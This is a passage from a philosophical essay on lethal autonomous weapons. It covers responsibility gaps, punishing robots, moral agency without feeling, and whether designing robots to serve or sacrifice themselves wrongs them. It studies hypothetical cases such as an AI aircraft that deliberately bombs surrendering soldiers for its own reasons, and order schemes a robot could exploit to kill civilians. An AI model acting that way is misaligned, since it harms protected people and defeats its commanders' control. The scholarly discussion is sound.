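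The fifth step is the hardest to accept. Nobody asks whether a rifle has permission to kill, because the soldier chooses the target. The step therefore requires a robot that is enough of an agent to take that choice away from the officer, but not enough of one to hold a permission itself. Skerker and colleagues reply that a robot could obey the laws of war better than people do just by seeing more and reacting faster, without any moral understanding. Such a robot seems possible, but if the officer sent it to the village to shoot anyone who attacked, it is natural to say that he killed the rifleman with a weapon that aimed itself. In that case he used his own permission and did not need to pass it on to the robot.

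### Unfeeling killers and feeling victims

Perhaps the objection is simply that it is wrong for something that is not conscious to decide to kill someone who is. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks this is what many critics mean when they say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. On this view, people have dignity because each has their own experience of life, and only another conscious being can appreciate what it means to end that experience.

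The legal scholar Christof Heyns, who reported on these weapons to the United Nations, objected that machines kill without anyone applying their mind to the decision. Haiden imagines a machine that reasons carefully about how to preserve life and would rather be destroyed than kill needlessly. He suspects that Heyns would still object to this machine, which may have a mind of some sort but lacks consciousness.

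Haiden then considers four reasons why this might matter, and concludes that none shows that such a killing must violate dignity:

- *Armies might come to think of their enemies as vermin.* This is possible, but an army could guard against it by counting the deaths and making commanders justify them.
- *The target cannot plead for his life.* A robot could accept surrender, and more predictably than a soldier, who might abuse his prisoner.
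- *The people who use the robot lose the chance to act morally.* They still decide whether to launch it.
- *It is disrespectful to send something that cannot appreciate life.* Suppose a newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. She does her best, but he might reasonably feel slighted. He might also be glad she came, if she has many readers and helps his career.

The reply about pleading is too quick, because surrendering is not the same as asking for mercy. The Strategy Bridge notes that people who feel compassion can decide not to kill someone even when they are permitted to. A rifleman who has dropped his weapon and is running away has not surrendered, but a soldier might let him go. Engineers could design the robot to let some such men go too, and those men would survive even though the robot might not be showing mercy.

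Requiring the killer to be conscious also seems wrong, because the critics seem to want a killer who feels how serious it is to kill. The indifferent soldier is conscious, so anyone who objects to him must want something more. DeGrazia imagines a robot that has experiences but cares about nothing. It would see the rifleman's fall as a change of shape and colour, and it is hard to see why the rifleman should prefer being killed by it to being killed by a robot that experienced nothing.

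Whether a person is owed that feeling may depend on the situation. MacIntosh thinks a nurse caring for a dying patient should feel compassion, and that a machine doing the same work would be second best. But he suggests that if a killing is necessary, it might be better done coldly and without guilt. The patient may spend weeks with the nurse and take comfort from her kindness, whereas the rifleman never meets whoever shoots him, and any regret the shooter feels comes too late to comfort him.

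### If robots killed fewer people

Madock thinks these arguments identify regrettable features of autonomous weapons but miss what matters most, reducing human suffering. He imagines an ideal war in which two states agree to send only robots, to fight in a zone without civilians, and to accept the result. He argues that this war must be permissible because nobody is hurt. Sparrow's account and the one based on right reasons would both still forbid it, he argues, so both must be mistaken.

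But robots kill no people in this war, so Sparrow's objection to the disrespect shown to human targets does not apply. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to machines making decisions about life and death, and they allow other considerations to outweigh their objection. All four can accept robots that shoot only at each other.

A better test would involve robots that shoot at people. Suppose 1,000 riflemen will fight either soldiers, who will kill 100 of them, or robots, which will kill 80 because they can take more prisoners. Madock's principle favours the robots if nothing else changes. Sparrow replies, in his interview with Ethics & International Affairs, that saving lives cannot justify every method. Bombing a kindergarten might frighten an enemy into surrendering early and save many lives, but it would still be wrong. However, the children have a right not to be attacked at all, whereas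 the riflemen are already lawful targets. The same 1,000 men are also at risk either way, and using robots lowers each man's risk of being killed from 10 per cent to 8.

Many of the riflemen would probably choose to face the robots. Sparrow has criticised a similar appeal to the preferences of civilians in Pakistan, who were said to favour drone strikes over attacks by the Pakistani army. He says a choice between two threats is hardly free consent. He is right, and the riflemen's preference would not make an unjust war just, but it would show how much they minded being killed by a robot. A man who would choose the robots only if they reduced his risk below 9 per cent thinks death by robot is about a ninth worse than death by soldier. His complaint could be real and still matter much less than a modest improvement in his chance of survival.

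MacIntosh questions whether robots are as different from soldiers as critics suppose. Much of law and morality consists of following rules, and societies divide the work so that nobody has to master all of it. A private, for example, does not decide whether to go to war. Officials who use checklists to decide which refugees to admit already work like slow parts of a machine. Many refugees would resent this, but often because a checklist can miss something important about them, which is a complaint about how well the checklist works.

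MacIntosh agrees that a robot free to choose its own actions should do the right things for the right reasons. By this he largely means that it can choose an act because it seems right, defend the choice, and learn from others when it is mistaken. Instead of feeling sympathy, it might be more inclined to give up a goal the more that pursuing it would frustrate other people's goals. He still doubts that a robot without feelings could be a full moral agent, because he thinks a full moral agent must care about something.

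The table shows what it would take to remove the rifleman's complaint on each view.

| View | What would remove the complaint | Does the unfeeling robot qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules cannot capture moral judgement | Reliable decisions | Yes |
| Killing requires the right reasons | Moral motives, and probably consciousness | No |
| Robot killing shows disrespect (Sparrow) | A change in what people take it to express | Not while people see it as contempt |
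| The target has given no permission (Skerker and colleagues) | The capacity to act on moral reasons, which requires valuing its own life | No |
| Only a conscious being may decide to kill another | Consciousness, and probably felt concern | No |
| Human suffering matters most (Madock) | Behaviour that reduces suffering | Yes, if people suffer less overall |
| Soldiers, too, largely follow rules (MacIntosh) | Reliable behaviour, and the ability to defend and correct its choices | Probably, though it would not be a full moral agent |

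To satisfy Skerker and colleagues, an army would have to build a robot that valued its own life and understood that it could die. The rifleman would then have no special complaint about being killed by a machine, but the robot might have a complaint against the officer who risked its life by sending it to the village.

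## Would a robot that can be held responsible also be one that can be wronged?

An army that wants its robots to be responsible for what they do faces a similar difficulty. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. He concluded that a machine could be held responsible only if it were so much like a person that sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nobody.

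### The surrendering column

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The AI knows what the bombs will do, and it has not mistaken the soldiers for anyone else or misunderstood its orders. It also has a reason, though a bad one. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or the deaths would frighten other troops, or the attack is revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

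Sparrow holds that armies may fight only in ways that leave someone answerable for the deaths. He says that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Courts also can't enforce the laws of war if there is never anyone to convict. He accepts that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to a kind of weapon for which having nobody to blame would be normal.

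The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they had warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, the army would have accepted that risk. An AI that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither wanted nor could have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who shells a ridge is responsible for the shells that land on a farm, even though he did not aim at it. Sparrow thinks this rule works for a robot that is merely unpredictable. But if the robot really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders only influence what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame him for the robot's choice.

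That leaves the machine. Sparrow's argument about it has four steps:

1. Someone is responsible for a crime only if it makes sense to imagine punishing them for it.
2. Nothing counts as punishment unless it makes the offender suffer, in a way that could move other people to pity or remorse.
3. A machine that could suffer like this would be a full moral person.
4. So an army that sent a responsible machine to war would have to care about its destruction as much as about a soldier's death.

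The first step doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the punishment. A murderer who dies during his crime is still guilty, because it makes sense to say what punishment he would have deserved.

Sparrow next considers what an army might do to a guilty robot. It could stop the robot's wages, lock it up, send electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. Any of these might satisfy people's desire for revenge, but he thinks none would be punishment unless the robot suffered. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears were grinding for lack of oil, or that it had been unable to play chess online. He also asks what would follow if it turned out that another aircraft had dropped the bombs. If the army had really punished the robot, people would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something in return.

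A machine that passed this test would have the same claims on people as a human soldier. "Our machines would have become our soldiers," Sparrow writes, and the army would have lost its reason for building them. He doubts that any machine will ever pass, for reasons he gave earlier when discussing the Turing Triage Test.

Being punished for a war crime takes more than the ability to suffer, which dogs have without being persons. To suffer punishment as punishment, the robot would have to understand what it had done, see why others condemned it, and mind. A robot that could do all that would have most of what people ordinarily think makes a person. The claim that punishment must hurt is weaker than the step from suffering to personhood. Sparrow allows in a footnote that punishment may not need to make offenders suffer if its aim is to reform them.

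### Child soldiers

Sparrow argues that a robot could be independent enough to excuse its commander and yet not be responsible itself. He thinks child soldiers are already in this position. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions that the adults who sent him don't control. But he can't fully understand the moral significance of killing, so he is not a fit subject for punishment. When an army of children kills civilians, Sparrow says, no one is responsible for their deaths.

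The difficulty with sending a child to kill is that the child could choose to do something else, not that children are unreliable. Sparrow points out that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. A bomb cannot choose, so whoever drops it is responsible for what it does, while an adult soldier understands enough to be responsible for his own actions. Sparrow expects robots to enter the region between these two cases and stay there. An army that used them would have to treat somebody unfairly. If it blamed nobody, it would wrong the people its robots killed unjustly, and if it blamed the officer, it would punish him for something he could not control.

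The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow, because people do blame the adults. Recruiting children under fifteen is a war crime, and most people would also hold a commander partly to blame for the villagers his child soldiers killed, because he armed people who could not understand what they were doing. An officer who sends out an aircraft that he has little reason to trust seems to blame for a similar reason. The case is harder if he had good reason to trust it, for example because it had correctly accepted 10,000 surrenders in realistic tests before it bombed the column. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, but the bombing also seems more like one of the rare accidents that Sparrow tolerates. Sparrow could answer that if the aircraft really chooses its targets, the officer isn't responsible for its lawful killings either, and those would not be rare.

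Child soldiers differ from Sparrow's robots because the worst thing about sending a child to war is usually what it does to the child. Sparrow agrees that the lack of responsibility is not the main wrong in that case. Children can therefore be wronged without being fully responsible for what they do, but that doesn't show whether a robot could be responsible without being able to be wronged.

### Zárdai's dilemma

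Zárdai, who described the patrol that spared a child, builds on Sparrow's problem. His argument leaves no acceptable way to build a complex robot that decides for itself whom to kill. In outline, *Zárdai's dilemma* runs as follows:

1. Only something that can be morally responsible may decide, without a person's control, whom to kill in war.
2. Moral responsibility takes capacities much like those of a healthy adult human, including the capacity to feel.
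3. An army could wrong a robot that had those capacities, much as it could wrong a human.
4. It is wrong to make such a being solely in order to send it to war.
5. By 1 and 2, a robot unlike us may not decide whom to kill.
6. By 3 and 4, nobody may make a robot like us for war.
7. So nobody may build robots to decide whom to kill in war.

Zárdai draws the capacities in the second premise from the way people praise and blame one another. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment. On this view, a responsible robot would need to:

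- have values, and be able to think about whether they are good ones;
- make plans, rank its goals and revise them;
- recognise facts as moral reasons, as when a sister's illness is a reason to visit her;
- have feelings, and be able to develop empathy;
- know that it has something to lose by being injured or ceasing to exist;
- understand praise and blame, and be able to blame others.

Zárdai argues that a robot could be responsible for its actions even if its design and experiences completely determined them. He draws on an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which scientists have secretly put a chip in a man's brain that will make him shoot his victim if he decides not to. The man decides to shoot, so the chip never intervenes. He could not have avoided shooting, but he is still to blame. Zárdai sees no obstacle in principle to building a responsible robot, although no existing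 machine comes close.

Zárdai gives two main moral reasons against making such a robot for war. It could suffer and be afraid, and its makers would be sending it into situations that often end in death. It would also have a barren life because it would exist only to fight, whereas a human soldier had a life before the army, usually has one afterwards, and may be serving to support a family or save money for a business. He compares making such robots to creating slaves.

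His other reasons are more practical. Robots with a human psychology could be bored, frightened, angry or mutinous, and they would perform only about as well as people, since a mind that worked very differently would no longer be humanlike. Engineers would also have to decide which humans to copy, and the people who fight best may not be the kindest. These points suggest that the project would be foolish, but they don't show that it would wrong the robots.

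The fourth premise does not cover robots that would lead full lives and spend only part of them in the army, which Zárdai sets aside. If such robots volunteered, an army might be entitled to accept them on the same terms as human recruits. But losing one would then mean losing a soldier, which is again Sparrow's conclusion. Whether it would be better to design robots that were glad to go to war is a separate problem.

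Zárdai replies to several objections. One is that a being without a birth and a childhood could not be a person. He answers that responsibility depends on how a being reasons and decides, not on where it came from. Another is that armies want robots because they do not reason like people. He accepts this for jobs such as clearing mines or carrying supplies under fire, but not for decisions to kill.

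The most important objection is that engineers could program a robot to weigh up when to fire without giving it any values of its own, as with the automated gun turrets South Korea has placed on its border with the North. Zárdai replies that such a machine only pursues goals it cannot question. He thinks arming it is too dangerous if it is also complex, because nobody will fully understand what it is doing. He makes an exception for simple weapons whose operators fully understand them and could explain their behaviour to a tribunal.

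That reply relies partly on unpredictability, but people are unpredictable too. Zárdai himself expects humanlike robots to be subject to anger and temptation, so they might be harder to predict than a well-tested machine with no feelings. If armies may still trust human soldiers with decisions to kill, there must be another reason, most obviously that soldiers can be held responsible for what they do. His dilemma therefore depends on whether a robot could be responsible for its actions without feeling anything.

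### Controlling a robot without hurting it

One reply is that armies can get almost everything they want from punishment without robots suffering. The philosopher Maciej Zając defends this view in *Punishing Robots*. He accepts Sparrow's claim that neither programmers nor commanders can fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous robot does. But he distinguishes four functions of punishment: incapacitating offenders, rehabilitating them, deterring crimes, and making offenders suffer because they deserve it (*retribution*). An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by reprogramming or retraining it, even if the robot feels nothing.

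Deterrence is harder, because people fear punishment partly for how it will feel. Zając argues that a robot with goals would also avoid whatever made those goals harder to reach. He illustrates this with different orders to clear a house of armed enemies:

- *Order 1: clear the house without killing any unarmed people.* A robot that understood this order and had no other purpose would never kill an unarmed person, because doing so would mean failure. Zając calls this prevention and thinks it is better than deterrence.
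- *Order 2: clear the house without killing more than three unarmed people.* Each killing uses up part of the allowance, so the robot has a reason to avoid it in case it needs the allowance later.
- *Order 2b: clear the house, but if any unarmed people die, the mission will count as a failure with a probability of 90 per cent.* The robot will kill an unarmed person only if its chances of success are otherwise very poor.
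- *Order 3: shoot everyone in the house.* A robot that can follow only this sort of order is like a grenade, and the commander who uses it takes all the blame.

Zając points out a flaw in Order 2. Suppose the house has four rooms, with three civilians in each, and the robot clears three rooms without killing any of them. It then has no reason to save its allowance, so it might throw grenades into the last room. He concludes that a person should supervise the robot where possible and change its orders as the mission goes on.

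Order 2b has a similar flaw. Suppose an unarmed man is blocking a doorway. The robot has a 40 per cent chance of clearing the house if it waits for him to move, and a 95 per cent chance if it shoots him. Shooting him would trigger the penalty, which cuts the 95 per cent to 9.5 per cent, so the robot waits. But if it has already killed somebody, the penalty applies whatever it does next, and shooting becomes the better choice.

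| Situation | Chance of success if it waits | Chance of success if it shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has died yet | 40% | 9.5% |
| One unarmed person has died | 4% | 9.5% |
| One has died, and the penalty applies again for each further death | 4% | 0.95% |

The last row shows that a better order can solve the problem. If a commander thought through the incentives and such a robot could tell who was unarmed, he could deter it quite precisely without making it suffer.

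Retribution is the remaining aim, and Zając doubts that it matters much once the others are met. Countries often give up retribution for peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito of Japan. He thinks that if robots reduced deaths among soldiers, that would easily outweigh losing the chance to make someone suffer.

Zając's argument shows how to control a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot is responsible for what it does. A robot that follows Order 1 because it has no other purpose resembles a very sophisticated safety catch. It would never have bombed the column, whereas Sparrow's aircraft had its own reasons for doing so. If a robot did go wrong, Zając would have the army retrain it or take it out of service, which would protect the next column but leave the families with nobody to blame. If the robot kills within its orders, he thinks the people who wrote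 the rules are to blame for any excessive harm. This is a good answer for the three deaths that Order 2 allows, but it means that a human is responsible for them.

Zając's argument therefore challenges the first premise of Zárdai's dilemma, that only a responsible being may decide whom to kill, but not the claim that a responsible robot would have to feel.

### A robot that deserves blame but feels no pain

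Zac Cogley rejects that claim in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023), arguing that a robot could deserve blame for bombing the column even if nothing the army did could cause it pain.

Cogley argues that a useful robot working among people must learn from its mistakes, because people behave in ways too varied and surprising for fixed rules. People learn partly from other people's criticism, and he thinks the robot should too. He calls the internal state that would make this possible *machine guilt*. It records that the robot did something wrong and how serious it was, and it changes how the robot assesses similar actions in future. Like Arkin's guilt score, machine guilt is a functional emotion, but it would alter the robot's judgement, whereas Arkin's score only takes weapons away.

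Cogley gives the aircraft a more understandable motive. Enemy troops had recently pretended to surrender and then attacked, so this time it killed the men deliberately. He thinks it would deserve blame for two reasons. Blame marks an action as wrong, and killing the men was wrong. Blame also invites the wrongdoer to admit the fault, and the aircraft could admit its mistake and report how it had changed.

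Cogley then asks whether the army should punish the aircraft. He grants that punishment, by definition, harms someone, so he uses "punishment*" for doing the same things to a robot that feels no pain. The army might disable the aircraft to express condemnation, to teach it and other robots, and to restore trust. If those aims justify punishing people, he says, they also justify punishment* for robots. Some people might object that the robot had not suffered. Cogley replies that if they want suffering only for its own sake, they should question their reasons for punishing humans.

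A soldier whose brain injury has left him unable to suffer might still understand perfectly well why it is wrong to shoot prisoners. If he shot some because guarding them was tedious, most people would surely blame him. This is a strong reply to the claim that blame requires suffering. But the soldier is still a person, and it would be wrong to send him needlessly to his death, so the example doesn't show that something can be responsible without having moral status.

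To separate those as well, Cogley limits what the robot can do. It could make moral judgements only about fighting, just as a program that plays Go brilliantly may be useless at chess. It would have few projects of its own, and engineers could leave out the mechanisms that produce pain in animals. For these reasons he thinks it would not be a moral patient, so an army could send it to be destroyed without wronging it. He adds that engineers have a duty to check whether they are right about this.

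The limits create a difficulty because Cogley says that the robot would lack "full moral agency", yet he wants it to deserve blame for a war crime. To see what is wrong with bombing the column, it would have to understand more than the difference between fighters and civilians. It would also have to understand that the men wanted to live, that they had given up their only protection because they trusted their enemy, and that others would now be afraid to surrender. A robot that understood all this would have a fairly wide understanding of human life. With a narrower understanding, its "guilt" would seem more like an error report.

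Cogley concedes that engineers might instead design robots that correct themselves as soon as somebody tells them they have done wrong, without needing punishment*. Such robots would be convenient, but it would be harder to see what blaming them adds to correcting them.

Cogley also describes an experiment in which people played a game that involved finding at least seven objects in a room. A robot called Robovie then insisted that they had found only five. Of the participants, 65 per cent held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, whereas none said the same of a vending machine. He uses the result to show that people might be satisfied with blaming robots. But researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were blaming a machine for something people had decided. An army might take advantage of this tendency to avoid questions about its own decisions.

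Cogley does not think it is enough to find someone to punish. An army could make its officers liable for whatever their robots did, and this might encourage them to use the robots carefully. But an officer who had done nothing wrong would not deserve the punishment.

### Acting on moral reasons without feeling

Whether Cogley's robot could deserve blame depends on whether something that feels nothing can act on moral reasons. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* (Scheessele, 2018) presents moral status as a pyramid, with moral agents at the top and merely sentient beings below them. Anything at the top also meets the requirements for the lower levels. The pyramid describes the traditional view well, but Scheessele assumes this ordering without arguing for it.

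Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made the best-known attempt to loosen the connection between agency and the mind. In their 2001 conference paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they count anything that can be a source of moral action as a moral agent. A later paper by Floridi, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, adds that such agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility, which he calls "mind-less morality". On this view, the aircraft is a moral agent because it caused a great evil, and the army has good reason to stop it. But the aircraft need not be responsible, because responsibility requires the right kind of intentions.

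Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that identifying a moral agent is the same as identifying someone who can deserve praise or blame. The disagreement is partly about words, because Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" for things that are not responsible. Their view therefore gives no example of a responsible robot that nobody could wrong. It does show that an army can trace harm to a robot, and disable it, without deciding whether the robot deserved blame.

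Véliz herself thinks that a moral agent must be sentient. She adapts the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and it moves when she asks it to because it is hurting her. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain and does not know what it is doing to her. More generally, she argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and therefore cannot act for moral reasons. Locking such a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since it would not miss its freedom. She also warns that if people blame robots, the humans who built and used them may escape blame.

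Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that humans usually notice moral reasons through feelings, but that other ways are possible. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people want pain to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is normally wrong. This knowledge would be enough for the being to work out what it owed to others. Semler thinks that if it helped a stranger because it believed helping was right and wanted to do what was right, it would have acted for a moral reason. On this view, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and it need not involve feeling. Praising such an agent to make it happy would be pointless, but it could still deserve praise.

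Véliz cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent yet feel no remorse, and concludes that they cannot appreciate morality. Semler suggests they may instead be moral agents who behave badly. But psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, so they offer only limited evidence of what a being with no feelings at all would be like.

Semler seems to be right about knowledge. Most of what makes it wrong to bomb the column concerns trust, surrender and the men's wish to live, and a being could learn about these without having felt pain. Véliz is more persuasive about caring. A robot might know all these facts and give them great weight in its calculations, and one could still ask whether they mattered to it. Semler would say they do if they reliably guide its actions for the right reasons, but Véliz would say this leaves out what makes them matter. Better engineering could make the robot's behaviour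 more convincing without resolving that disagreement.

### Four kinds of robot

Responsibility and the capacity to be wronged can combine in four ways.

| Kind of robot | Example | Could there be one? |
|---|---|---|
| Not responsible, cannot be wronged | The supply cart | Everyone here accepts this. Floridi and Sanders would call some such machines moral agents |
| Not responsible, can be wronged | The dog-like robot; among humans, a child soldier | None of these authors rules it out, though Véliz thinks sentience may need a biological body |
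| Responsible, cannot be wronged | Cogley's robot | Yes for Cogley, within its own field; possible for Semler if only conscious beings can be wronged. No for Sparrow, Zárdai and Véliz. Zając thinks armies do not need it |
| Responsible, can be wronged | The soldier-like robot | Possible in principle for Zárdai; Sparrow doubts it will ever exist; Véliz thinks it would probably need a body like ours |

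A robot that could be held responsible but could not be wronged would escape Zárdai's dilemma. An army could let it decide whom to kill, because it could answer for its decisions, and could send it to be destroyed without wronging it.

Even if responsibility does not require feeling, there are reasons to doubt that a robot could be held responsible but not wronged. Some accounts of moral status that compete with DeGrazia's treat desires or self-government as enough. Semler's robot would have moral status on those accounts, because it has desires, reflects on moral reasons and changes its mind. Zárdai also mentions, without developing it, the Kantian argument that humanlike agents are persons and that nobody may use persons merely as means. A Kantian might apply this argument to any being that can act on moral reasons, whether or not it feels anything.

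Sparrow's remark about innocence suggests a more direct argument. Suppose Cogley's robot is capable of deserving blame, but another aircraft bombed the column. If the army blames the innocent robot and destroys it as punishment, it treats the robot unjustly and so seems to wrong it. Cogley could answer that the accusation is only inaccurate, as when a teacher marks a correct answer wrong, and that the harm is to the robot's training. But a mistaken mark matters mainly because it is unfair to the pupil. If a false accusation could not be unfair to the robot, it is harder to believe that the robot could deserve a true one.

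This argument gives the robot only a limited moral status. A being might have a claim not to be blamed for somebody else's crime but no interest in continuing to exist. If so, the army could wrong it by falsely accusing it, but not by sending it down a mined road. The third premise of Zárdai's dilemma is that an army could wrong the robot much as it could wrong a human, which requires more than this limited status.

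### The premise that matters most

Zárdai's dilemma depends most on its second premise, specifically the claim that a responsible robot would have to feel. This claim connects the two halves of the argument by explaining why the robots that may decide whom to kill are also the ones that nobody may make for war. It is also the claim Zárdai argues for least. He assumes that a machine with all the other capacities would be conscious, because people use felt experience when they share someone's joy or pity someone's loss. That describes people well, but Semler argues that other beings might do these things in a different way.

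The first premise is just as necessary, and anyone who cares only about how well robots behave will reject it. But Zárdai supports it by appealing both to responsibility and to the danger of arming something nobody understands. The fourth premise is the most secure if the robot really has a human's feelings and no life outside the army.

Someone who rejects the second premise still has to show that a responsible robot without feelings would lose nothing that mattered to it if a mine destroyed it. Zárdai thinks a responsible being must know that it has something to lose. But perhaps a robot could understand what death means to the men in the column without minding its own destruction. An engineer might therefore try to build responsible robots without a wish to survive, so that an army could lose them with a clear conscience.

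## Would it be acceptable to build robots that want to be sacrificed?

Suppose engineers build a robot that is a person and would be glad to die clearing a mined road. It understands the danger, and when an officer asks for a robot to go first, it volunteers at once. Many people would find this more disturbing than a robot that had to be ordered to go. Yet it is hard to say who has wronged the robot, since it is getting what it wants.

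The wrong could lie in giving a robot the wish to be sacrificed or in acting on that wish. An engineer does the first when he designs the robot, and an officer does the second when he sends it to be destroyed. An argument that justifies the engineer's decision may not justify the officer's.

### The Person-o-Matic

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks humans could make artificial persons who want to serve them without wronging those persons. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, first defended this view against what he saw as a consensus that such service would be a new form of slavery. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person out of flesh or metal with whatever built-in desires the user selects. He considers a series of buttons:

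1. The machine makes an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA. This seems no worse than existing fertility treatment.
2. It makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics. Parents already try to raise children like this.
3. It makes someone who enjoys making other people happy above all else.
4. It makes someone who loves doing laundry as much as humans love food.

Petersen finds no principled reason to stop before the last button, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether the person is made of flesh or metal.

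One objection is that the launderer's desires are not really its own, because somebody else chose them. Petersen replies that nobody chooses their most basic desires. Evolution gave humans hunger and breeders gave Labradors a love of fetching, but the dog's desire to fetch is still its own. An artificial person could also reflect on its desires and reason itself out of them, as Gandhi did when he fasted. If the launderer did this, Petersen says, it would be wrong to make it keep doing laundry.

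Another objection is that a life of laundry is a poor one and it would have been kinder to make a sculptor. But a sculptor would have been a different person. Without a love of laundry, the launderer would never have existed, so it is hard to see how its makers harmed it. Philosophers call this the *nonidentity problem*. Petersen accepts that it might be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, because the world would then contain less well-being, but he sees nothing wrong with making both.

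Petersen defends designing robots that want to serve, but not robots that want to be sacrificed. He says it would be wrong to design people who want to kill, or who crave tasks that are dangerous for them. He would therefore object to an army designing a person who loves walking into minefields. He suggests that good engineering could make such tasks safe for robots instead.

Petersen does not explain why, and his own argument makes that hard to do. The minefield-lover could not have existed with other desires either. Its life might be short but happy, and he allows people to create lives that are worth living but less than ideal. The difference may be that the launderer can satisfy its desire for years, while the minefield-lover destroys itself and loses everything else it might have enjoyed. That is a good reason to prefer the launderer, but it doesn't show that pressing the fifth button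 wrongs anyone.

Petersen's view would also create a problem for an army in peacetime. He says that if people stopped wearing clothes, they would owe their robot launderers some unnecessarily dirty laundry. By the same reasoning, an army that had made robots who loved danger would owe them danger after the war. It would have to leave them frustrated, change their desires, or blow them up for no reason.

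In any case, the nonidentity problem excuses only the engineer, because the robot already exists when the officer chooses who goes down the road, and he could keep it back. He needs another justification, and the obvious one is that the robot agreed. The philosopher David Enoch notes that a person's consent affects what others may do to them, but adds that perhaps it must be free, autonomous and informed. The robot is well informed about mines, but it is much less clear whether its agreement is free and autonomous.

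### Dying for a 5 per cent risk

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) reply to Petersen with several imaginary cases, including one about a platoon of human and AI soldiers. The AIs are as intelligent, funny and compassionate as the humans, and they talk just as eagerly about seeing their loved ones after the war. But their programmers have permanently disposed them to give up their lives to spare a human soldier even a small risk. One of them would throw itself in front of a truck that had a 5 per cent chance of killing a human comrade. The AIs are proud of this disposition and call it honour and duty.

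Schwitzgebel and Garza think these soldiers probably lack self-respect. In the truck example, the AI accepts certain death to prevent a twentieth of a human death on average, so it treats its own life as worth no more than a twentieth of a human's, even though the example assumes that the two lives matter equally. The AI would also jump on a grenade that landed in a trench. If the grenade would have killed four people, a human who did the same would be a hero. The fault is therefore that the AI will die to prevent so little harm, rather than that it is willing to die at all.

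Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the designers for this and propose that any AI with a human's moral status should have a proper sense of its own worth. Engineers could comply, for example, by building the AI to sacrifice itself only if it expected to save more than one life. It would still jump on the grenade but would ignore the truck unless more than twenty people faced the same 5 per cent risk.

An officer who already had the original AIs in his platoon would face a different problem, because protecting them might upset them. Schwitzgebel and Garza borrow an example from the novelist Douglas Adams, in which a talking cow that wants to be eaten takes offence when a diner orders salad. The diner is still right to order the salad, and the officer should likewise hold the AI back from the truck, as he would a human who valued his own life so little.

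### Two probes

Schwitzgebel and Garza find Sun Probe a harder case. It is a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to plunge into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. Its first thought is to dive. It adjusts its instruments as its theories change, sends back its final insights, and dies in ecstasy. The mission is important enough that a human scientist might give their life for it, so the probe doesn't obviously lack self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza even see something beautiful in it.

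Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, and slowly decides to become a solar scientist. Second Probe eventually makes the same dive, for the same reasons and with the same joy. They think this choice is more fully its own because it had years to consider other ways of living. They conclude that designers should give any AI that can reflect on its values a real opportunity to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

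Petersen could ask how two probes with the same thoughts and desires at launch could differ in freedom. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele to give a reason to think they could. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is not, and is thriving in her own way until the dean hypnotises her into wanting what Ann wants. The two are now psychologically alike, but only Beth has lost some of her autonomy. This shows that the history of a desire can matter, but not that Sun Probe has the wrong kind of history, because the dean overrode desires Beth already had, and Sun Probe never had any other desires.

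A simpler difference is that Second Probe has tested its wish. It has met people who wanted other things, and it still wants to dive. Nobody, including Sun Probe, knows whether Sun Probe's wish would survive the same test.

### Wronging someone who is no worse off

Bales makes the case for willing servants as strong as he can. His imaginary servants enjoy their work, never do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. He still thinks there are strong reasons not to create them, because creating them would damage their autonomy in two ways.

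- *What they want.* A servant whose only basic desire is to satisfy other people's desires has no independent aims. Bales compares it to a wife, imagined by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who chooses her clothes and her guests entirely to please her husband.
- *Why they want it.* Their makers gave them these desires for the makers' own benefit, and so treated persons as tools.

A robot that wanted whatever its commander wanted would lack independent aims, but one that wanted to rescue wounded soldiers would have an aim of its own, because it would still want to rescue them if its commander stopped caring. The complaint that robots are treated as tools could still apply to both, if the army chose their desires to make them convenient to lose.

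Bales also answers the nonidentity problem. He argues that people can wrong someone without making them worse off, as when a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier. A more telling example, which he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, is a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child may be better off than if it had never existed, but the couple have still acted wrongly. If they had instead planned to sell the child to an army, making it enjoy battle would hardly excuse them.

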